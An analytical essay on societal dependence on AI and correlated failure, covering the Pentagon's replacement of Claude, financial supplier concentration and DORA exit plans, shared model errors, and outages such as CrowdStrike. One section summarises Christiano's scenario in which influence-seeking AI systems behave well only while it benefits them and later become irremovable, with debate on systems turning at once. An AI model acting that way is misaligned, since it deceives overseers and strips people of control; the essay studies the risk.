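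Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reports that xAI, a possible alternative, had won approval for classified work that same week. But approval didn't make an immediate switch possible. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that in mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start replacing the products in use for the Iran operations.

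According to Military Times, Claude was hardest to replace in Maven, a platform run by the technology company Palantir that helps the military analyse intelligence and choose targets. Palantir had built many of Maven's prompts and workflows with Claude, so it had to substitute another model and rebuild parts of the software. Developers stood to lose the agents they had built to search large amounts of data, and some staff went back to searching by hand in Excel. The head of one defence contractor estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

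The move took less time than that estimate but more than the order allowed. On 10 September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October, 220 days after the original order and more than five weeks past the six-month deadline, the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

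Accounts conflict on when Maven stopped using Claude. Michael said in September that all of Maven's work had moved off Claude months earlier. But people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the Pentagon was still using Claude in the week before the October announcement, and several described it as part of Maven, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Palantir may have moved its main workflows while some users kept access to Claude, but neither report confirms this. Neither account is conclusive, because Michael had a decision to defend and many of the other sources were anonymous.

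The length of the delay doesn't measure dependence by itself. Some staff went slowly because they preferred Claude, and the chief information officer of another federal agency planned to prolong its phase-out in the hope of a settlement. People who expect an order to be reversed have little reason to rebuild anything. The Pentagon would have learned more by recording which tasks stopped, which ones staff did by hand and how many mistakes they made. It hasn't published such figures.

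The quality of the replacements is equally uncertain. One contractor complained in March that xAI's Grok gave inconsistent answers to the same question. In September, Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster. Both could be right, since OpenAI and xAI released better models in between. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems. That official blamed the government's AI platform, which didn't let staff build agents or connect AI to their email, so the comparison mainly reflects those restrictions rather than Claude's quality.

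This case is evidence against the strongest version of the claim that entanglement is irreversible, at least for a single supplier. The Pentagon replaced a deeply embedded model in just over seven months, during a war. But it had advantages that other organisations may lack. Anthropic's models kept working throughout the phase-out, at least three rivals wanted the contracts, and the Pentagon could pay for the move. If Anthropic had gone bankrupt in March, the military would have had days instead of months to replace its models.

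The withdrawal also replaced one AI model with others, so it can't show what the military would lose without any AI. The military's dependence on AI in general may have grown in the meantime. One official told Vincent that staff must run work through AI at least once before bringing it to him. He wanted to make them learn a new skill, but a rule like this gives them less practice at working without AI.

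### Who has power over the model

In Emerson's terms, the Pentagon's dependence gave Anthropic power over it, and the Pentagon reduced that power by finding other suppliers. Michael told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the leading model changes so often. But competition between suppliers doesn't remove the influence each has over its own model.

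That influence was central to the lawsuits. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the supply chain designation by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude after delivery. The court still considered it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Almost any company that sells a frontier model has trained it and could in theory update it, so by this reasoning a government that switches suppliers would face the same kind of risk from the new one.

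The US District Court for the Northern District of California had ruled for Anthropic in August on a designation made under a different law. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the court called the record behind the government's actions "slim". Seventeen former national security officials later argued that the Washington ruling would discourage AI companies from setting safety limits and could leave the government without access to Anthropic's Mythos model (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). In November the government was still opposing a rehearing by the full appeals court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

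How suddenly the relationship ended matters more to the question of dependence than who was right. Most planning for a supplier's failure assumes a technical fault or a bankruptcy. Here the software worked and the supplier was willing to continue on its own terms, but a disagreement over those terms forced the customer to leave.

### Reliance on a few suppliers in finance

Financial regulators have paid more attention than most public bodies to supplier concentration, the reliance of many institutions on a few suppliers. In 2024 the Financial Stability Board, an international body of central banks, finance ministries and regulators, listed it among the main ways AI could make the financial system less stable. If one model serves hundreds of banks, its failure can affect them all at once.

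The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed British financial firms the same year. About three-quarters of the firms used AI, and outside suppliers provided a third of their AI applications, up from 17 per cent in 2022. The three most common suppliers made up 73 per cent of the cloud providers that firms named, 44 per cent of the model providers and 33 per cent of the data providers.

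These are counts of named suppliers, so they don't show how much work would stop if a supplier failed. A bank might use its supplier's model only to summarise meetings. The firms said just 2 per cent of their AI applications made decisions with full autonomy, which suggests that people could still have taken over much of the work. But the survey predates most of today's agents, and banks may have handed more work over to AI since.

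The figures can also understate concentration, because two of a bank's suppliers may use the same underlying model. To find this out, the bank or its regulator has to ask the suppliers whose model they use.

### Rules that require a way out

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. A firm that buys technology services for a critical or important function must have an exit strategy that identifies alternatives and sets out how it would move the service and its data to another supplier or bring them in-house, without disrupting its business or its service to customers. Its contract must also provide for a transition period during which the old supplier keeps the service running.

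DORA covers AI when a critical function relies on it, but a firm may not recognise when that happens. Suppose a bank introduces an AI assistant to help staff check suspicious payments. In the first year the assistant only drafts notes, and the bank reasonably treats it as non-critical. By the third year, half of the experienced checkers have left and the others can't keep up without it. The assistant has become critical without anyone deciding that it should, so the bank may never write an exit plan unless it reviews how staff use the assistant.

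The law requires firms to test their exit plans sufficiently and review them periodically. It doesn't require a bank to stop using its supplier for a day, and managers can test a plan by talking through a scenario. Such a discussion can reveal that nobody knows where the prompts are stored, but not whether a replacement model will catch the same fraudulent payments or whether staff can do the checks by hand. Banks don't normally publish their test results, so outsiders can't tell how many of the plans would work.

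British regulators also ask firms to plan for a "stressed exit", such as one after a supplier's insolvency, when they cannot count on an orderly handover. The Pentagon's withdrawal was orderly by this standard and still overran its deadline. The transition period that DORA requires would help little in a stressed exit, because a bankrupt supplier may be unable to honour its contract.

A bank could get better evidence by moving one real task, such as checking a tenth of its payments for fraud, to its backup for a week each year. Staff could check another sample by hand, and the bank could then compare the delays and missed frauds with its usual results. Running the normal system alongside would protect customers. The bank would also learn how many experienced checkers it still has, which is not information it can get from a supplier contract.

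## When shift and dependence meet: shared failures and slow recovery

A bank that moves some of its fraud checks to a backup for a week is preparing for one supplier to fail while everything else keeps working. In 2019 Paul Christiano described a scenario in which much of the rest would stop working too. It combines distribution shift with dependence, so it is an extreme case of premise 4, that dependence makes failures harder to notice and harder to undo.

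### Christiano's cascade

In Christiano's scenario, AI systems already do much of the work of companies, police forces, government offices and armies when a local shock occurs, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems face situations unlike their training and fail. Their failures enlarge the disturbance, which pushes more systems out of distribution, and those fail too. Frightened people make further mistakes. Christiano thought people without AI could hardly withstand this unless they had already made a large effort to depend less on fragile machines, and that such an effort might be very expensive.

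On a smaller scale, suppose a flood closes a port and starts a chain of failures, each of which gives the next system an unfamiliar input. A shipping company's software sends timber by routes it has never used, and deliveries arrive at random. This causes shortages of a kind that are new to the wholesalers' pricing systems, which produce absurd quotes. The furniture maker's agent, trained to favour low quotes, then orders everything from brokers.

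Whether a cascade like this dies out depends on how many further failures each failure causes. If each failed system makes *r* others fail on average, and *r* is below 1, the total number of failures, including the first, averages about 1/(1 − *r*). That is 2 failures if *r* is 0.5 and 10 if *r* is 0.9. If *r* is above 1, the cascade can keep growing until few connected systems are left to fail. A buyer who can take over from a failing agent stops the failure from spreading, so dependence tends to raise *r* by leaving fewer buyers able to do this. Christiano's scenario requires a high *r* across much of the economy, and nobody has measured it.

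In the original scenario, some AI systems also seek influence and behave well only while it benefits them. Once people could no longer recover from a general failure, those systems would have less reason to cooperate, and people would face capable systems they could not remove. A cascade can happen without influence-seeking systems, but the claim that society would never recover depends heavily on them, since people have usually rebuilt after disasters.

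In 2021 Christiano told Daniel Filan why people would find it hard to take back work they had delegated to AI. He was imagining a world with about ten AI workers for every human. People might have nothing comparably efficient to give the work to, or they might discover that things were going badly only when AI systems already controlled the means of replacing them. The Pentagon replaced Claude in just over seven months, so neither obstacle prevented the switch, though the replacements were also AI models.

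Critics objected that the systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would police each other. They argued that a coup by every world leader on the same day might also be impossible to undo, but that doesn't make it likely. Defenders replied that systems could turn at the same time without agreeing to, as many Chinese military commanders did when they became warlords in the early twentieth century.

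Another objection is that the scenario is vague. It does not specify whether armies or power supplies would have to fail, or how a recoverable shock differs from an irrecoverable one. The objection is fair, because without those details hardly any evidence could count against the scenario. Christiano himself thought people would more likely than not avoid a catastrophe.

### How losses can grow while failures become rarer

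Harm can grow while the error rate falls, as in the earlier example of the purchasing agent's first and third years. A simple model of one firm, with no cascade, splits the cost of each failure into the loss per day and the days to recover:

yearly loss = unfamiliar episodes × chance of failure in each × loss per day × days to recover

The numbers in the table are invented for illustration. One unit of loss could be $10,000.

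| Case | Episodes a year | Chance of failure | Loss per day | Days to recover | Failures a year | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little dependence | 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heavy dependence | 2 | 0.1 | 5 | 4 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Heavy dependence, fast recovery | 2 | 0.1 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Heavy dependence, very reliable AI | 2 | 0.02 | 5 | 4 | 0.04 | 0.8 |

From the first row to the second, better training halves the number of unfamiliar episodes and makes the agent less likely to fail in each, so failures drop from one a year to one every five years. But the agent now places most of the orders, so a day without it causes five times the loss, and the remaining staff need four days to take over. Each failure therefore causes a loss of 20 units instead of 1, and the yearly loss rises from 1 to 4.

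Greater reliability reduces the yearly loss when failures fall by a larger factor than the loss from each failure rises. If each failure loses 20 units, the agent's chance of failing in an unfamiliar episode has to drop below 2.5 per cent for the yearly loss to fall below its starting level. Alternatively, the firm can keep the less reliable agent and learn to recover in less than a day.

Even a higher loss may be worth accepting if the agent saves the firm enough. But a firm that could survive a loss of at most 15 units would close after its first failure, however good the yearly average.

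Recovery time includes the days before anyone notices the failure. If the agent stops working, the furniture maker finds out within an hour, but if it keeps placing plausible orders with brokers who won't deliver, the company may need weeks to notice, or longer if its staff have lost the skill to recognise a bad order. A failure that is harder to notice therefore also takes longer to undo, which connects the two halves of premise 4.

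### Ten firms and one model

The model treats each firm's failure as a separate event. Suppose ten firms each have a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year. If their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is 0.01 to the tenth power, or one in a hundred billion billion. If all ten use the same AI model, and it fails for everyone or for no one, the chance is 1 per cent. The average number of failures is 0.1 a year in both cases. At least one firm fails in about 9.6 per cent of years when the risks are independent, compared with 1 per cent of years when the AI model is shared, but in those years all ten fail. This is correlated failure, in which many systems fail together because they share a model, data, supplier or weakness.

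Correlated failure can also raise the average loss, because firms share the people who help them recover. Suppose a region has 20 freelance buyers, each of whom needs four days to get a workshop ordering timber by hand. A workshop that fails alone recovers in four days. If 100 workshops fail together, the buyers work through them in five rounds, and the average recovery takes 12 days. Each workshop's average loss per failure triples, even though it fails no more often.

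*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) calculates how much money a financial firm would need to set aside to cover an agent's losses in 99 per cent of cases. The firm would need $2,245 for a single agent, but only $153 per agent if it had 256 independent agents, because they rarely fail together. If all 256 shared one underlying model, it would need $782 per agent, about five times as much. These figures are theoretical, so the ratio could be quite different for real agents.

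### Whether different models make different mistakes

Buying different models helps firms avoid correlated failure only if the models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice tests, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so random guessing would have produced a match a third of the time. In another set, the rate was 42 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent by chance.

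Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Buying the two best models may therefore provide less protection against shared errors than buying two mediocre ones, although the mediocre ones will fail more often.

Some of this agreement could arise without any shared weakness. Question writers often include one especially tempting wrong answer, and people choose it too. If the answer key is wrong, good models will agree on a correct answer that is marked wrong. But Kim and colleagues found the same pattern when 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions, a task without prepared wrong answers.

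Shared errors also limit what firms gain by asking several models and taking the majority answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but majority voting does not show which model is right.

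Voting has worked better for computer programs, though programs can still share failures. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents and a million test inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the instructions.

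Even so, combining the programs in threes and taking the majority result cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. About two-thirds of the possible trios never failed. A larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), used 12 models, 224 problems and five programming languages. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), it found that a vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their failures were independent. Using different models therefore helps, but a firm that assumes their failures are independent will greatly underestimate its risk.

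### Sharing a model that is usually right

Agreement between AI systems is useful when they are right. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, divide each AI trader's behaviour into a part that pushes the price towards the asset's true value and a remainder. If the remainders have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average across *N* traders is

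(1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ²

As more traders join, the first term shrinks because their separate quirks cancel out, but the second stays the same. If σ² is 1 and ρ is 0.5, one trader has a variance of 1, ten have 0.55, and a million still have about 0.5. When the researchers gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios, the part that didn't cancel was about half of a single model's variance. More capable models again behaved more alike.

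They then simulated markets in which copies of one model traded alongside others that traded at random. With accurate information, adding AI traders kept the price closer to the true value. In another version, they gave every AI trader commentary that the displayed value was 25 to 30 per cent too high, with instructions to trade on a lower figure. In markets with only AI traders, pricing errors rose to five to seven times the baseline. One of the three models traded in the wrong direction more often than in the right one.

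The false commentary told the models what to do, so the experiment doesn't show how often real traders would be fooled, but it does show how similarity among AI traders can steady a market for years and then make it fail. A firm or regulator that judged the AI traders only by the good years would wrongly treat that steadiness as evidence that they were safe.

A shared model can also lower the quality of decisions without a shock. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved this for two firms that each hire one person. (Monoculture here means that everyone uses the same algorithm.) Each firm can use its own manager's ranking of the applicants or a more accurate one from a shared algorithm.

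For example, suppose there are three applicants, one excellent and two equally unsuitable. Each manager ranks the excellent one first 60 per cent of the time, second 20 per cent and last 20 per cent. The algorithm ranks her first 70 per cent of the time, second 15 per cent and last 15 per cent. If both firms use the algorithm, she gets a job unless the algorithm ranks her last, so her chance is 85 per cent.

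If both firms use their managers, the firm that chooses first hires her 60 per cent of the time. When it misses her, the other firm's manager, who ranks the applicants separately, picks her 70 per cent of the time. That is the 60 per cent of cases in which she ranks first, plus half of the 20 per cent in which she ranks second, because in half of those the applicant ahead of her has already been hired. Her total chance of being hired is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7, or 88 per cent. The firms do better with the less accurate rankings because the managers make different mistakes.

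However, neither firm has a reason to switch back to its manager on its own. If the firms choose in random order, each has a 42.5 per cent chance of hiring her while both use the algorithm. A firm that switched back alone would have only a 40.5 per cent chance, but if both switched back, each would have a 44 per cent chance. Competition can therefore keep firms on a shared system that leaves them all slightly worse off.

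The loss in this example is small, and other work suggests that it often will be. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the loss in one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues more broadly that the usual objections to monoculture fail or are not decisive, and that an analogy with crop disease is not enough to condemn it. Both are good replies to the claim that sharing an algorithm is always harmful, but they are less reassuring about a sudden failure. A hiring market still works if it chooses slightly worse applicants, whereas a workshop stops working if it loses its only way to order timber.

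### Safeguards that fail together

Firms often protect themselves by adding more checks. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much the added protection depends on whether the checks fail independently. If ten safeguards each fail 10 per cent of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, all ten fail together 10 per cent of the time, so nine of them add no protection.

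Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems pursue their developers' goals and listed the conditions that might defeat each one. Three of the cheapest, which train a model on people's ratings, another AI's ratings, or supervision from a weaker source, shared nearly all their weaknesses. Six of the seven depended on good behaviour carrying over safely from training to new situations, so a single distribution shift could defeat several at once. Dung and Mai based this on their own judgement, not tests, and call the analysis exploratory.

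Experimental evidence supports Catalini and colleagues' warning that AI checkers may share the blind spots of the systems they check. When Kim and colleagues had language models grade other models' answers, the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions that there is still little evidence of correlated failures among agents in actual use. Most of the studies above test models on prepared questions or in simulations. They show that shared mistakes are common, but not how often they cause many organisations to fail at once.

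### Quant funds, CrowdStrike and the November outages

Older technology provides some real cases. In August 2007, several quant funds, which use computer models to choose investments, suddenly lost large sums while the stock market hardly moved. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo simulated a simple strategy of this kind, which lost about 7 per cent in three days and regained most of that on the fourth. They suggested that at least one large fund had sold its shares quickly, which lowered the value of similar funds' holdings and forced them to sell too.

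This resembles Christiano's cascade in that each fund's reaction created unusual conditions for the next. The funds had arrived at similar investments by similar methods, though they had not bought the same program. Khandani and Lo could not examine the funds' own trades, so their explanation remains a hypothesis. The quick recovery also makes the episode a weaker model of lasting collapse. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that AI could make recovery harder. In earlier models of finance, the danger falls as soon as investors stop acting on the same signals, but in the paper's model investors cannot easily reverse their adoption of AI. This result is theoretical, and nobody has yet observed the effect.

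The CrowdStrike failure was larger and took longer to repair. On 19 July 2024, the cybersecurity company sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A new rule for detecting attacks required 21 inputs, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. Earlier tests missed the mismatch because they never used the 21st input. The fault was in ordinary code, not in anything an AI system had learned, but it had the same form as a failure under distribution shift.

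CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not download the correction, so staff had to repair them one at a time. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, and was still cancelling them after its main American rivals had largely recovered. The airlines had suffered the same fault, so most of the difference in their losses came from how long they took to recover.

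In November 2026, many people suspected AI of causing a series of outages. A failure at Microsoft disrupted email around the world, and a fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours. United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency also had problems within days. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?*, Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix from the summer and said "AI / agents" were not the cause. The US government said there was no sign that the latest outages were connected.

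AI may have contributed indirectly to one of the November outages. AI tools had recently helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and organisations were rushing to repair them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including at the NSA, had failed to restart after these repairs. If he is right, a discovery made with AI changed conditions for systems that had no part in it. But the NSA mentioned only routine maintenance in its statement, and nothing in the reports suggests that one organisation's outage caused another's. The outages are therefore evidence that many people depend on a few large systems, but not that AI systems fail in cascades.

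### When small failures teach

Power grids and aviation are the best counterexamples to premise 4. Modern societies depend on both far more than they did a century ago, and both have become much more reliable. Arnold Barnett of MIT estimated that a passenger's risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from about one in 350,000 around 1970 to one in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. Grid operators normally keep enough spare capacity to lose any single large power station or line without a blackout. Heavy dependence helped make both systems more reliable because it gave governments and companies a strong reason to pay for spare parts, inspectors and training.

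Both industries also learned from failures. In August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power, partly because a utility's alarm software had failed and its operators hadn't noticed. The United States then made its reliability standards mandatory. In aviation, pilots can report near misses confidentially, so airlines can often fix a problem before it kills anyone.

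A shared AI model could make this kind of learning faster, because when the developer corrects the model, every customer gets the correction. By contrast, when one human buyer learns to recognise a dishonest broker, buyers elsewhere may never hear of it. Ten firms that share a model may therefore suffer more from its first failure but less from later ones.

But people can learn only from failures that they notice and survive. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) accept that repeated trials correct mistakes in most fields. They argue that this would not work for judging whether a very powerful AI system is safe to release, because a wrong judgement could cause a catastrophe before anyone found the mistake. They also expect the mistakes of AI researchers that share training data to be more correlated than those of human researchers. The furniture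 maker's bad orders are far easier to learn from, because people eventually notice that the timber is late.

When failures are rare, staff also get less practice at handling them. In the first row of the loss model, a firm has 20 unfamiliar episodes in five years and almost certainly experiences a failure. In the second row, it has ten episodes, each with a 10 per cent chance of failure, so it has about a 35 per cent chance of avoiding failure altogether. Its staff may then face their first failure when each day costs the most. Christiano made the related point in 2019 that people who become good at stopping small failures early may get no medium-sized ones to warn them of a large one. Simulator training, which Bainbridge proposed for plant operators, can make up for some of the lost practice.

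Suppliers can also keep a shared fault small by updating a few customers first, as CrowdStrike began doing after its 2024 failure for the kind of update that had caused it. Customers can also delay installing updates. Brett Goldstein, a former chief information officer of Chicago, used to hold back software repairs until other organisations had found out whether they broke anything. Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, argues that companies no longer have time for this, because attackers began exploiting the AI-discovered PHP flaws within days. Waiting can spare a company a fault that hits everyone who installs a repair at once, but it also leaves the company open to attack through the flaw that the repair would have closed.
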